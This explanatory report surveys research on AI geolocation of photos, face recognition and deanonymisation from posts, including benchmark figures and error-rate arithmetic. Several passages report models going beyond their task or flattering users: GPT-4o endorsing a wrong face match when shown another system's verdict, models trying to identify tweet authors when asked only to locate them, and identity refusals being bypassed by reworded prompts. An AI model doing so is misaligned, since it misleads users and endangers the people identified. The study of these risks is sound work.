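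Ordinary people set a much lower standard, which general assistants have exceeded for some time. In a Street View test in *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities* (Jay, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), the human participants had an average error of 5,633 km. Two random points on the globe are about 10,000 km apart on average, so the participants did better than chance but often guessed the wrong continent.

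Professional investigators don't usually stop at a guess. 澎湃新闻's *明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026), from the fact-checking desk of a Chinese news site known in English as The Paper, describes the usual method. Checkers compare landmarks, road layouts and landforms in a picture with satellite maps until they can confirm the coordinates. This can take a long time, but when the details match, they know they have found the place. A model that answers in seconds from one image performs a different task, and its median distance error doesn't measure whether anyone can rely on a particular answer.

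The evidence supports a narrower claim than Anthropic's. The best models beat almost everyone at locating a single photo in a short time, but nobody has shown that they beat skilled people who have maps and several hours.

### Bellingcat's three rounds

Bellingcat has tested general assistants on its own photos three times. In June 2025 it ran 500 trials with 25 of its staff's holiday pictures, which came from every continent and included both city streets and remote countryside. OpenAI's o4-mini-high won clearly. Google Lens, a reverse image search tool that investigators had long relied on, still beat most of the other models. (The October 2026 article, as first published, wrongly names the winner as GPT 4o-mini, a different OpenAI model.)

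The second round came two months later, and GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reprints the results. Bellingcat dropped five photos it had published in the meantime, leaving 20, and scored each answer from 0 to 10 for accuracy and specificity. Google's AI Mode, a search feature running on a version of Gemini 2.5, came first. It was the only model to identify a beach hotel in Noordwijk, in the Netherlands, with a Ferris wheel behind the dunes. Most older models had named the right country but not the town, and many had chosen Scheveningen, a Dutch resort with a Ferris wheel on its pier.

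OpenAI's new GPT-5 did worse than the model it replaced. Two of its more powerful versions placed the Noordwijk beach in France. GPT-5 Thinking chose the wrong country for a street lined with skyscrapers, while o4-mini-high had found the exact street. Bellingcat called this a considerable downgrade and suggested that the ability to locate photos might plateau or even decline. But the test used only 20 photos, so a few of them can change the models' ranking substantially.

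The third round, in October 2026, was much harder. Postma and Ramalho used 52 photos that had never appeared online and asked for a single set of coordinates instead of a description. They tested Claude, Grok, Gemini, ChatGPT, Mistral and Kimi models. They also tested two specialist systems, the commercial service GeoSeer and the academic model GeoCLIP, which matches photos to coordinates.

Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. The top models placed more than half of the photos within 25 km of the correct location, although Bellingcat had chosen difficult pictures. Several models placed at least 10 of the 52 within 1 km. General assistants also outperformed a commercial geolocation service, but Bellingcat did not test GeoSpy or any other product that only the police can buy.

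Ten photos out of 52 is 19%, but with a sample this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 32%. A model that located ten photos might therefore be half as good as one that located 14, or just as good. The test can show that the leading models belong to a strong group, but it can't reliably rank them within it. The 52 pictures were also chosen to be awkward, so they aren't a fair sample of what people post online.

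Bellingcat's result agrees with Anthropic's, whose best four models placed between 17% and 24% of photos within 1 km. This agreement matters because the two tests have different weaknesses. Anthropic's large test used old public photos that models might have memorised, a problem Bellingcat avoided in its smaller test by using photos that no model could have seen in training. Di Gisi, Fenza and colleagues point out in *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Closed-World Image Geolocation* that researchers rarely test models on images from outside public datasets, which makes the Bellingcat set more valuable than its size suggests. Bellingcat also tested Fable, which is missing from Anthropic's reported results.

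Postma and Ramalho accept that the models have improved a lot and that, under certain conditions, the models narrow down a location faster than a person could. They object to the word "superhuman" because no model came close to finding the exact spot every time. They think this is especially important because Anthropic was writing about military targeting, where a wrong location can lead to deaths.

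This is a good argument against relying on the models without a check, but a weaker one against Anthropic's claim, which compared typical errors with those of human players. A model can miss the exact spot in most photos and still come closer than almost any person would. A stalker may also need much less accuracy than a military planner, since someone who already knows roughly what a house looks like can check a few streets by eye.

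### Photos taken at home

Most tests use street scenes or holiday pictures, not the photos people most want to keep private. Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Doxing via the Lens*, built a test called DoxBench from 500 pictures they took with iPhones in six areas of California, including Los Angeles, San Francisco and Sacramento. They staged more than a hundred scenes, some selfies, to resemble what people post on social media. Some show house numbers, licence plates or the outside of a home.

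They counted guesses within 564 metres instead of 1 km. California's privacy law treats a device's location as sensitive personal information when it is accurate to within that distance. A circle of that radius covers almost exactly one square kilometre. They also tested 268 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. These people could search the internet but had little or no experience of locating photos.

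| | Photos with a usable answer | Median error on those photos | Share of all photos within 564 m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 4.4 km | 17.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 4.6 km | 19.7% |
| o3 | 81% | 5.5 km | 14.7% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 0.4 km | 6.0% |
| Non-expert people | 99% | 37.2 km | 6.0% |

The best models were about three times as likely as the untrained people to come within 564 metres. When GPT-5 could make three guesses, the share of photos it placed within that distance rose to 22%.

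The last column of the table is a better guide than the median error, which makes a model look more accurate if it answers only when the location is obvious. GPT-4o's median error was 400 metres, but it gave a usable address for only 13% of the photos, and those were evidently easy ones. When the researchers told it to work through the visual clues before answering, it gave an address for 74% of the photos it had passed over, with a median error of 15.5 km.

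The medians also look small because all the photos come from a few urban areas in one American state. Someone who recognises California and names the big city nearest to where the photo was taken is often within a few dozen kilometres. These figures are not comparable with Anthropic's, which cover every continent.

Homes were harder to locate than public places. The share of precise guesses was about 11 percentage points lower for photos of homes with nobody in view than for photos of people out in public, and about three points lower still for photos of people at home. It was under 4% for pictures that showed the location only as a reflection, for instance in a car door. An average of 15% to 20% therefore overstates how often these models could locate somebody from a selfie in their own garden, though a person who posts many such photos gives a model many chances.

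DoxBench also casts doubt on Bellingcat's finding that GPT-5 was a step backwards. Luo and colleagues found that GPT-5 beat o4-mini, placing 17.4% of photos within 564 metres against o4-mini's 12.1%. They ran o4-mini at a medium reasoning setting, whereas Bellingcat's winner was o4-mini at the high setting, and they used OpenAI's programming interface instead of the ChatGPT website. Either difference could have affected the results. But DoxBench's 500 photos are better evidence than Bellingcat's 20, so GPT-5 was probably not worse at locating photos overall.

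### Why the same model can look good or bad

Several of these tests included Gemini 2.5 Pro, so comparing its results keeps the model roughly constant while the photos vary. It placed 49% of Zhang and Cheng's panoramas within 1 km and 20% of DoxBench's photos within 564 metres. Some of that difference is due to DoxBench's shorter distance limit, but more of it is probably due to the photos.

Zhang and Cheng took their panoramas from within about 10 km of the centres of the world's thousand largest cities. Each panorama combined four views covering the full circle around a spot, so it usually included a shop sign or a bus stop. Mythos Preview, a much later model, placed 24% of photos within 1 km in Anthropic's test, about half of Gemini's figure on the panoramas. Anthropic's test used single Flickr photos from random places, which contain far fewer clues, so the lower score doesn't show that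 models became worse between 2025 and 2026.

*PIGEON* reports smaller errors in cities, with a median under 10 km for the most densely populated fifth of its test locations, compared with 44 km overall. Panoramas also improve accuracy. GeoVista, a small open model that can use tools, named the right city for 73% of the images in its developers' own test and did best on panoramas, according to The Decoder's *GeoVista brings open-source AI geolocation to near parity with top commercial models*. Naming the right city is a looser standard than coming within 1 km, so this result is weak evidence of how well GeoVista can find a street.

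Errors also tend to be either very small or very large. In the panorama test, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a median error of about 1 km but an average error of 141 km. Zhang and Cheng suggest that the model often depends on one decisive clue. If it recognises a station or reads a place name, it is almost exactly right. Otherwise it has to use broader clues such as Spanish colonial architecture, which could mean Mexico City, Lima or Madrid. A set in which many photos contain a decisive clue will therefore give much better results than one in which few do, even if both sets look equally varied to the people choosing them.

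A model's median error doesn't give a margin of error for its next answer, like the "accurate to 10 metres" that might come with a GPS reading. The guess could be on the right street or the wrong continent, and the explanation may sound equally confident either way. An investigator can guard against this by checking the answer on a map, but a careless user, or one who is angry with somebody, might not check.

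*Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (CJR, 2025) reports the poorest results, but for a broader task than locating photos. Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave seven chatbots ten published news photos and asked whether each was real and where, when and by whom it was taken. Only 14 of 280 answers (5%) had the location, date and photographer all correct. GPT-5 did best, at just over a quarter.

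The chatbots did better on location than on the date, and worst on the photographer, whose name is rarely visible in the picture. The 5% figure is therefore not their accuracy at locating photos. A fact-checker would normally get all three details by finding the original article with a reverse image search. Most of the chatbots instead wrote a description of the picture and searched for that, though it could fit many other photos equally well.

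One of the ten photos showed people walking through the flooded streets of Valencia in October 2024. Perplexity, an AI search service, used a Spanish number plate, the style of the buildings and the brown water to identify the correct city and date, and then found the photographer. Grok also detected the plate and the buildings, but one person was wearing a "Venice Beach" T-shirt, and Grok placed the flood in Venice, Italy.

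## Can general assistants recognise faces?

A face doesn't contain clues to a person's name the way a street contains clues to its location, so a model can name someone from their face only if it has already learned which name goes with it. General assistants can do this for many celebrities, but they can't name an ordinary stranger unless somebody supplies labelled photos to search. They can also judge whether two photos show the same person, though specialised software is more reliable, which matters when a wrong match would have serious consequences.

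### Celebrities, pairs of photos and strangers

A model can recognise a famous actor because it was trained on thousands of captioned pictures from the web that connect the face with the name. It learns to connect a type of roadside post with Austria in much the same way. Most people appear in few captioned pictures or none. In 2023 an early version of GPT-4's image feature could recognise OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but not other people who worked there, according to Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at the company. She said in *OpenAI worries about what its chatbot will say about people's faces*, a New York Times report reprinted by Deccan Herald, that the feature mainly recognised public figures, such as people with a Wikipedia page.

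Face verification means deciding whether two photos show the same person, without needing to know who it is. A phone does this when it checks its owner's face before unlocking. Specialised software such as Clearview's converts each face into numbers and compares them. An assistant instead receives both photos and a question, and replies with yes, no or a score.

Face identification means finding which of many people a photo shows, and it requires a gallery of photos to search. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, tested search software for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), mainly on 26.6 million photos of 12.3 million people. An assistant has no such gallery, because training adjusts a model's parameters without storing a collection of labelled faces. For most people, there was no labelled photo to learn from,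 so better vision wouldn't let the model name them. Clearview and PimEyes can lead a user to a stranger's name because they have collected such a gallery.

A user can, however, supply a small gallery. Someone who thinks a stranger works for a certain company could upload the portraits from its staff page and ask which one matches the stranger's photo. The assistant would then only have to compare that photo with each portrait. An assistant connected to a face-search service could return a stranger's name, but the name would come from the service's gallery. Clothing, captions or the setting can also identify a person without the face.

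### Why a small error rate becomes a large number of wrong matches

Verification software gives each pair of photos a similarity score and declares a match if the score reaches a chosen threshold. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2026) defines the two error rates in the usual way. The false match rate is the share of different-person pairs that the software accepts, and the false non-match rate is the share of same-person pairs that it rejects.

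A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where these two errors have the same rate. If it is 10%, the software accepts 10% of pairs that show different people and rejects 10% of pairs that show the same person. Random guessing gives an equal error rate of 50%.

The equal error rate is convenient for comparing systems, but few organisations would use the threshold that produces it, since they usually want to avoid false matches more than missed ones. *Position* (2026), a paper about age-estimation software, reports that standards from NIST and the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for secure logins, require a false match rate of no more than 0.01%. At that rate, the best face recognition systems miss fewer than 1% of true pairs.

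Even a rate that seems strict produces many mistakes in a large gallery. With a false match rate of 0.1%, comparing one photo with a million other people's faces gives

1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 wrong matches.

The table shows the expected number for other rates and sizes. The last column uses the 50 billion photos that Clearview counted in 2024.

| False match rate | 1,000 photos | 1 million photos | 50 billion photos |
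| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10 | 10,000 | 500 million |
| 0.1% | 1 | 1,000 | 50 million |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 100 | 5 million |
| 0.001% | 0.01 | 10 | 500,000 |

At a false match rate of 0.1%, a gallery of 1,000 people has about a 63% chance of producing at least one wrong match. These figures assume that the comparisons are independent and that the gallery is a random mix of people, so relatives and lookalikes would make wrong matches more likely. Search tools reduce the problem by listing the highest scores first, so the right person may be at the top even if hundreds of others also pass the threshold.

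Ranking the results doesn't help if the person isn't in the gallery, because every candidate is then wrong. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching More Accurately* (Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to detect this. The researchers searched galleries of up to 12,926 men with ten separately trained copies of AdaFace, a specialised model, and accepted a result only if all ten ranked the same man first. With clear photos, the method accepted almost everyone who was in the gallery and rejected 92% to 94% of those who weren't. Specialised software also struggles when the photo is bad enough. When the researchers reduced the photos to 14 by 14 pixels, to imitate poor surveillance footage, the method accepted only 28% to 46% of the men who were in the gallery.

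Vision-language models are also too slow to search a large gallery. Öztürk and colleagues needed about 20 days on a powerful Nvidia chip to run roughly 10,000 comparisons with each model, although many of these compared whole sets of pictures. Specialised software converts each face in the gallery into numbers once, and later searches only compare those numbers.

### How well do open models match two photos?

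The Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland has run several of the main tests. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2025) tested 27 open-weight models by asking them to say "yes" or "no" to whether two photos showed the same person. It used six standard sets of photos, each with about 6,000 pairs, half of them true matches. The best model, Alibaba's Qwen2-VL-7B, was right 81.1% of the time on average, compared with 97.3% for a specialised model.

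The gap was small for ordinary web photos (93.3% against 99.8%) and very large when the two pictures were taken up to 30 years apart (66.0% against 98.3%). Thirteen of the 27 models averaged under 54%, barely better than guessing. Some scored exactly 50%, which is what a model gets by giving the same answer every time. Larger models did not always do better, as a version of Qwen2.5-VL with 32 billion parameters did worse than one with 7 billion.

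In March 2026 Öztürk and colleagues, from the same institute, asked nine small open models for a score from 0 to 100 instead. One model gave only two different scores, so they left it out. The table shows the equal error rates of four others on two photo sets, IJB-C and RFW.

| Model | IJB-C | RFW |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FaceLLM-8B (trained further on faces) | 5.13% | 29.46% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 8.54% | 34.39% |
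| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 10.43% | 34.98% |
| Idefics3-8B | 11.21% | 35.08% |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B made more than three times as many errors on RFW as on IJB-C. The researchers attribute this to the number of pictures of each person, which averaged about 20 in IJB-C and fewer than four in RFW. The final score was averaged over all possible pairs of pictures, so one bad judgement mattered less in IJB-C. Someone who has only one photo of a stranger is closer to the RFW case. High accuracy on RFW is possible, since the specialised model in the 2025 benchmark was right on 98.4% of its pairs.

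The 2025 benchmark put general models at a disadvantage by using tightly cropped faces. *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* (Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of cropping on OpenCLIP, an open image model similar to CLIP. At a false match rate of 0.01%, OpenCLIP found 65% of true pairs in tight crops and 82% when the pictures also included hair, ears, shoulders and some background. AdaFace fell from 99% to 77% on the wider pictures because its developers had built it for tight crops.

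Some of OpenCLIP's gain may come from details other than faces, since two pictures from the same event can share a background or a suit. On a much larger set of 250,000 cropped faces, the best general model in the study found 50% of true pairs, while AdaFace found 99%.

### A newer model, and a misleading win

Newer open models are much better. *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition* (Estrada-Real, Alapatt and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them on 200,000 pairs of images from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a well-known collection of web photos. Google's Gemma 4 31B had a lower equal error rate than AdaFace, a specialist face recognition model, but the order changed when the researchers allowed fewer false matches.

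| | Equal error rate | True pairs missed at 0.1% false matches | True pairs missed at 0.01% false matches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.30% | 6.88% | 21.38% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.52% | 15.50% | 42.65% |
| InternVL3-8B | 3.29% | 34.13% | 63.58% |
| AdaFace | 5.62% | 6.05% | 6.13% |

The researchers suggest that coarse scoring is one reason for the general models' decline. When asked for a score between 0 and 1, the models mostly gave scores in steps of 0.05. If many pairs of different people share a high score such as 0.90, no threshold can separate them from pairs of the same person with that score. Specialised software gives much finer scores. Having one model combine the scores of two others reduced the best equal error rate to 1.17%, but the combined scores still missed 22% of pairs of the same person at the strictest setting.

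Gemma's lead on the equal error rate is probably misleading. Sony and colleagues tested AdaFace on the same collection, and it missed 0.9% of true pairs at a false match rate of 0.01%. Its equal error rate must therefore be at most 0.9%, compared with Gemma's 1.30%, because reaching the point where the two error rates are equal means relaxing the threshold, which cannot increase misses.

In the newer test, AdaFace missed about 6% of true pairs at both strict settings, which suggests that the misses had a cause unrelated to the threshold. The software that crops each picture may have picked the wrong face, a problem that Sony and colleagues had noticed in some of AdaFace's mistakes. If so, Gemma's advantage came from receiving whole pictures rather than from comparing faces better.

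Ordinary photos are also the easiest case for these models. *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models for Heterogeneous Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza, George and Marcel, 2026) tested open models on matching ordinary photos with infrared and thermal images, as police might do with footage shot at night. The models did worst on thermal images and never beat a specialised model trained for the task.

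### Commercial assistants

Researchers have published less about commercial assistants. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel tested none in 2025 because the licences for the photo collections didn't allow it. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (Elobaid, 2026) found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 90.0% of pairs correctly, compared with 69.5% to 75.8% for three small open models. Gemini never declined to answer.

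Gemini's accuracy ranged from 80.1% for Asian women to 94.5% for Black women and white men. With about 120 samples per group, each figure could be off by several points, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Open models don't show the same pattern. On IJB-C, white people had the highest error rate with five of the eight models that Öztürk and colleagues could score. Many specialised systems, by contrast, make more mistakes with darker-skinned people. Users therefore can't assume that an assistant has the same weaknesses as specialised face recognition software.

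Sony and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 200 pairs of photos from Labeled Faces in the Wild, including 100 that AdaFace had got wrong. When they asked whether the photos showed the same person, GPT-4o was right every time. When they gave it AdaFace's verdict and asked it to explain it, GPT-4o was right only 116 times. It agreed with AdaFace in 84 of the 100 cases where AdaFace was wrong, and sometimes described clear differences between two faces before calling them a match. Someone already convinced they have found the right person could easily ask the question in this way.

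The perfect score may also partly reflect GPT-4o's training, since the photos have been on the web for years and many show public figures. The researchers then tested 4,000 pairs from a harder collection, choosing those that were most difficult for AdaFace. GPT-4o was right on 74% of them, or 79% of those it answered. It declined 221 pairs, which the researchers attributed to uncertainty. Grok-4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, answered every pair but was right on only 59%, because it called most of them a match. It correctly separated only 26% of the pairs that showed different people.

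Both assistants beat AdaFace, which got 42% right, but the test consisted of AdaFace's worst cases. On a broader sample of more than 24,000 pairs, adding either assistant's score to AdaFace's did not improve the results.

These assistants date from 2024 and 2025. Gemma 4's results suggest that the leading assistants of late 2026 are considerably better at comparing faces, but none of these studies tested them.

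### OpenAI's decision in 2023

OpenAI could have released face recognition with GPT-4 but chose not to. When it announced the model in March 2023, it gave Be My Eyes early access to the image feature. The company helps blind people by describing what is around them. Jonathan Mosen, a blind tester in New Zealand, used the feature to tell the shampoo from the shower gel in a hotel bathroom. Later the app stopped describing people's faces to him and told him it had obscured them for privacy. He felt he should have the same information as a sighted person.

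According to Deccan Herald, OpenAI worried that naming people from photos would go beyond what American technology companies generally considered acceptable, and could break the consent rules for faceprints in Illinois and Europe. It also worried that the model would comment on someone's gender or mood, or invent a name. Agarwal said that, given a photo of a famous technology executive, the model might name a different one. Microsoft, which used the same technology in its Bing chatbot, blurred faces in the pictures users uploaded.

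OpenAI released the image feature more widely that September, after training the model to refuse to identify people. In the accompanying system card, OpenAI says that the model refuses to name a person in a photo or to say whether two photos show the same person. The company tested it on celebrities, members of Congress and its own employees, whom it included as examples of less public people. The model refused more than 98% of the time, and its accuracy was 0%.

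Blind users had sent Be My Eyes many passionate messages asking to know what people looked like. OpenAI therefore planned to let the app describe faces without naming anyone, and said it hoped to find a way to let the app name people one day. OpenAI left open whether a model should identify a historical figure such as Alan Turing.

### Refusal scores

The 0% measures how well OpenAI had trained the model to refuse, not how many faces it could recognise, because a model can refuse every request whether or not it recognises the face. OpenAI wrote that it could "steer" accuracy to that level. It measured the underlying ability separately, by testing whether the model could name celebrities and politicians and whether it could pick out a person from several pictures when given a reference photo.

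The same applies to later models. OpenAI (2025) reported refusal scores for o3 and o4-mini, the models that could zoom in on photos, and for the older o1. All three scored 1.00 on ordinary requests to identify a person. On adversarial requests, which try to get around the refusal, o3 scored 0.95, o4-mini 0.88 and o1 0.77. If the score is the share of requests that a model handled as intended, o3 failed on about one adversarial request in 20 and o1 on nearly one in four. OpenAI did not publish alongside these scores how often the names the models gave were correct.

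The rule against comparing two faces seems to have been less strict in practice. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model than the one in the 2023 system card, compared thousands of pairs for Sony and colleagues without objecting on privacy grounds. They used OpenAI's programming interface for developers, so the ChatGPT website may have behaved differently.

### Which assistants name people?

Companies have made different choices about naming public figures. In mid-2025 ChatGPT and Claude declined to name even Barack Obama from a photo, while Gemini and several open models from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba named him at once. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 also named him after a modest change to the instructions, so both could recognise him, and their refusals were a policy that users could sometimes get around. The lack of labelled photos was a much firmer barrier to identifying private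 individuals.

Google's newer models still named people in 2026, sometimes wrongly. In a test described in *Contrastive Privacy* (2026), researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro a picture of Leonardo DiCaprio and another person, which they had altered to protect DiCaprio's identity. When they asked who was in it, Gemini named the British politician Nigel Farage and the American broadcaster Tucker Carlson. When they asked again, it gave different names. It could find reasons why one of the people might be DiCaprio, but struggled to suggest him unprompted. A user who asked only once could not have told from the answer that Gemini was guessing.

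## What can they work out about a person from posts and public records?

General assistants can use a person's writing, and the records that others keep about them, to learn about that person without a photo. They can do this in three ways. Attribute inference means deducing facts that the person did not state, such as their age, job or home town. Deanonymisation means linking an anonymous account or text to a named person, or to another account run by the same person. Retrieval means looking up something already published, such as a home address on a people-search site, without any deduction.

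An assistant may do all three in a few minutes. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which no single post or list reveals who owns an account. A student posts an acceptance email from a security conference, with the name blacked out, and says it is for a "first paper". Another post mentions good food near campus, and the platform displays the city it came from. If that city has only one university, an assistant can infer the student's university, retrieve the conference's public list of papers and authors, and find the name.

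### Age, income and home town from Reddit comments

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), a study from ETH Zurich, was the first to measure attribute inference by language models on a large scale. The researchers gave nine models 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked them to infer eight attributes of each writer. GPT-4 was the strongest model they could test at the time. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 answered Melbourne, where drivers commonly make this unusual manoeuvre.

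GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three was right 95.2% of the time. It did best on sex (97.8%) and place of birth (92.7%), and worst on education (67.8%) and income (62.5%). It identified the writer's location in 86.2% of cases.

These figures measure agreement with human readers, because none of the Reddit users confirmed the answers. The researchers spent about 112 hours reading the profiles and scored the models only against the answers they were fairly sure of. A wrong guess by GPT-4 counted as correct if the researchers had made the same mistake. They had also rated about three quarters of the answers as easy. But the researchers could use search engines and see which forum each comment came from, and GPT-4 could do neither. The models did the work 240 times as fast and at roughly a hundredth of the cost.

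GPT-4 still got 55% of the locations right after commercial software had removed places, organisations, dates and ages from the comments. Such software removes place names like "Melbourne" but leaves indirect clues, such as a mention of a hook turn, a traffic manoeuvre common in that city.

### A week of tweets

In 2026, Anthropic tested how closely newer models could locate someone's home from text. It used GeoText, a public collection of tweets from 2010 that includes their coordinates and replaces all usernames with codes. The researchers took each user's home to be the centre of the small area where they had tweeted most. They hid the coordinates and gave each model a restricted search tool and one week of posts from each of 1,697 users.

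| Model | Median distance error | Share of users for whom it searched |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 20.1 km | over 99% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 20.9 km | over 99% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 21.7 km | over 99% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 26.4 km | 57% |
| GLM 5.2 (open-weight) | 31.0 km | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31.3 km | over 99% |
| Always guessing New York City | 727 km | – |

An error of 20 km usually means the right metropolitan area but the wrong neighbourhood. At least one of the six models reliably placed the user's home within 1 km for only 135 users, or 8%. Of these, 95 had given their location away by mentioning a university hall, a named venue, a street, a postcode or something similar. Another 17 had been less explicit, and the models found them through dialect, slang, local radio and television, transit lines or sports teams. For most of the other 23, a model worked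 out the city and answered with its centre, and the user happened to live nearby.

Without the lucky guesses, 112 users remain, or 6.6%, and no single model can have found more than that. The same models placed up to 24% of Flickr photos within 1 km, although their typical error was larger. The two tests used different people and places, but a higher rate for photos makes sense, because a photo shows where the photographer stood, while most tweets about a football team or a late train only narrow down the region.

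Finding the 95 users is therefore weak evidence of unusual skill, since a patient human reader could have found many of them. The 17 are more troubling for anyone trying to stay anonymous, because it is much easier to leave out a street name than to hide a dialect.

The tweets had been public for 16 years, so the models might have memorised them. To check, the researchers gave the models the codes of 185 other users, without any posts, and asked where those users lived. The median errors were between 800 and 2,000 km, while always guessing New York gave 677 km for this group. A monitor also blocked any search that contained a user's code or a passage copied from a post, and the search logs contained no attempt to find the dataset. These checks make simple recall unlikely but don't rule it out, because a model that couldn't connect a code with a city might still recognise the wording of a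 tweet from its training.

The models regularly tried to identify the users, although the task was only to locate them. One user's memorial post included a grandmother's surname. Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview each searched for the surname or for family records, found the area where the family lived, and gave a location 87 to 95 km from the user's home. Anthropic suspects that models with unrestricted search and several rounds of research would do better, but it is wary of testing this.

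### Putting a name to an anonymous account

Deanonymisation is older than language models. Latanya Sweeney showed in 2000 that postcode, sex and date of birth together single out about 87% of Americans. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov later matched anonymous Netflix ratings with public film reviews. Their method needed data arranged in columns, though, and most of what people write online is free text.

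Language models can identify some people from their ordinary writing. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and usernames, then gave a description of each person to an AI agent with web search. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for nearly all the others.

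The system correctly identified 226 of the 338 people, a recall of 67%. Of the 251 answers it gave, 226 were correct, a precision of 90%. The whole process cost between $1 and $4 per person.

This test couldn't separate the model's contribution from the search engine's, so the researchers built a second system without web search. They gave it 987 LinkedIn profiles and had it look for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. A language model summarised what each account revealed about its owner. Software then converted the summaries into lists of numbers, as GeoCLIP does with photos, and picked the 100 accounts most similar to each LinkedIn profile. A cheap model chose the most likely match, or none, and a stronger model checked the choice and assigned a confidence score. Raising the minimum score for accepting a match increases precision but reduces recall.

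| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adapted Netflix method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Similarity search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Similarity search, then model reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The reasoning step made the most difference where mistakes mattered most. The comparison with the Netflix method is less fair, because it was designed for film ratings, not careers. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with a classical method on Netflix data and found a smaller gap. With the least information per person, the agents identified 79.2% of people and the classical method identified 56.0%.

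People who have written more are much easier to identify. Lermen and colleagues also divided the activity of each of 9,781 Reddit users into two parts, one from a general film forum and the other from several specialised ones, and tried to match the parts using only the users' opinions of films. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of users who had discussed one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had discussed ten or more.

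### Why a real search would be harder

People who link their forum account to LinkedIn aren't trying to hide, and they probably reveal more in their comments than people who are. Lermen and colleagues accept that the recall they measured is therefore likely to be higher than it would be for most accounts. They argue that precision should carry over better, because poorer clues shouldn't make a cautious system guess more often.

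Precision also depends on whether the right person is in the collection at all, which was always true in the LinkedIn test. The researchers give a formula for this:

precision = πT / (πT + πF + (1 − π)N)

π is the share of accounts that have a true match in the collection. Of those accounts, the system matches a share T correctly and a share F with the wrong person. It also wrongly matches a share N of the accounts that have no true match. If T is 45%, F is 0.5% and N is 1%, precision is 99% when every account has a true match. When only one in a hundred does, precision falls to 31%, so most of the names the system gives are wrong. Large face galleries produce wrong matches for a similar reason.

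An attacker can reduce false matches by accepting only the most certain ones. Lermen and colleagues estimate that if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their method could still find about 9% of the matchable users at 90% precision. But the method would then have to wrongly match only about one in a million of the accounts that have no match, and they tested only 5,000 such accounts. Even if it made no mistakes on those, the true error rate could be as high as 0.06%, and at that rate nearly all the matches it reported would be wrong. The results for known pairs of accounts are much more reliable than this estimate.

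*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) avoided the problem of unknown identities by using new texts about real people. Wen and Li chose 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit question-and-answer forum and linked to pages about their work. A language model used facts from those pages to write an invented interview with each person, and reviewers removed direct identifiers. Human judges could not tell these interviews from real ones. The researchers then told models to name each interviewee, and blocked search results from the forum.

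The five best set-ups identified between 47% and 48% of the people. Two of the five used open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash. Average time per interview ranged from 41 to 258 seconds across the five. The hard part was finding a page about the right person. Once the person's name appeared in the search results, the models gave the right answer 91% of the time.

Three open-weight models also identified 15% to 28% of the people without any search. A model that has learned about someone's career can recognise a description of it, so it doesn't need a gallery as face identification does.

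Masking the remaining names, places and organisations did little to prevent identification. In a sample of 143 interviews where at least one set-up had identified the person, masking reduced average accuracy from 75% to 62%, and at least one set-up still identified 85% of the people. A job, a project and the years someone spent on it can be enough to identify them, even without names.

The 48% figure applies to people with pages about them on the web, who had chosen to make themselves known. When Wen and Li tried to identify the people in 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published without names, they could verify matches for only 43 (3.4%). They may have missed some, since they had no list of correct answers. Lermen and colleagues tried 33 scientists from the same collection who had talked about their past research, and judged that their agent had named nine correctly and two wrongly.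 Published papers make scientists easier to identify, and most people have nothing comparable.

### Linking accounts in an invented protest movement

Anthropic also tested whether models could tell which accounts belong to the same person, without having to name anyone. The models also had to sort people into targets of interest, their close associates and bystanders. The 200 tasks were set in two fictional protest movements, one in Mexico City and one in Kolkata, so the test resembles state surveillance of dissidents. A language model wrote the posts and messages, which imitated WhatsApp, Telegram, Instagram and Facebook.

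Anthropic scored both parts with F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) in one number:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

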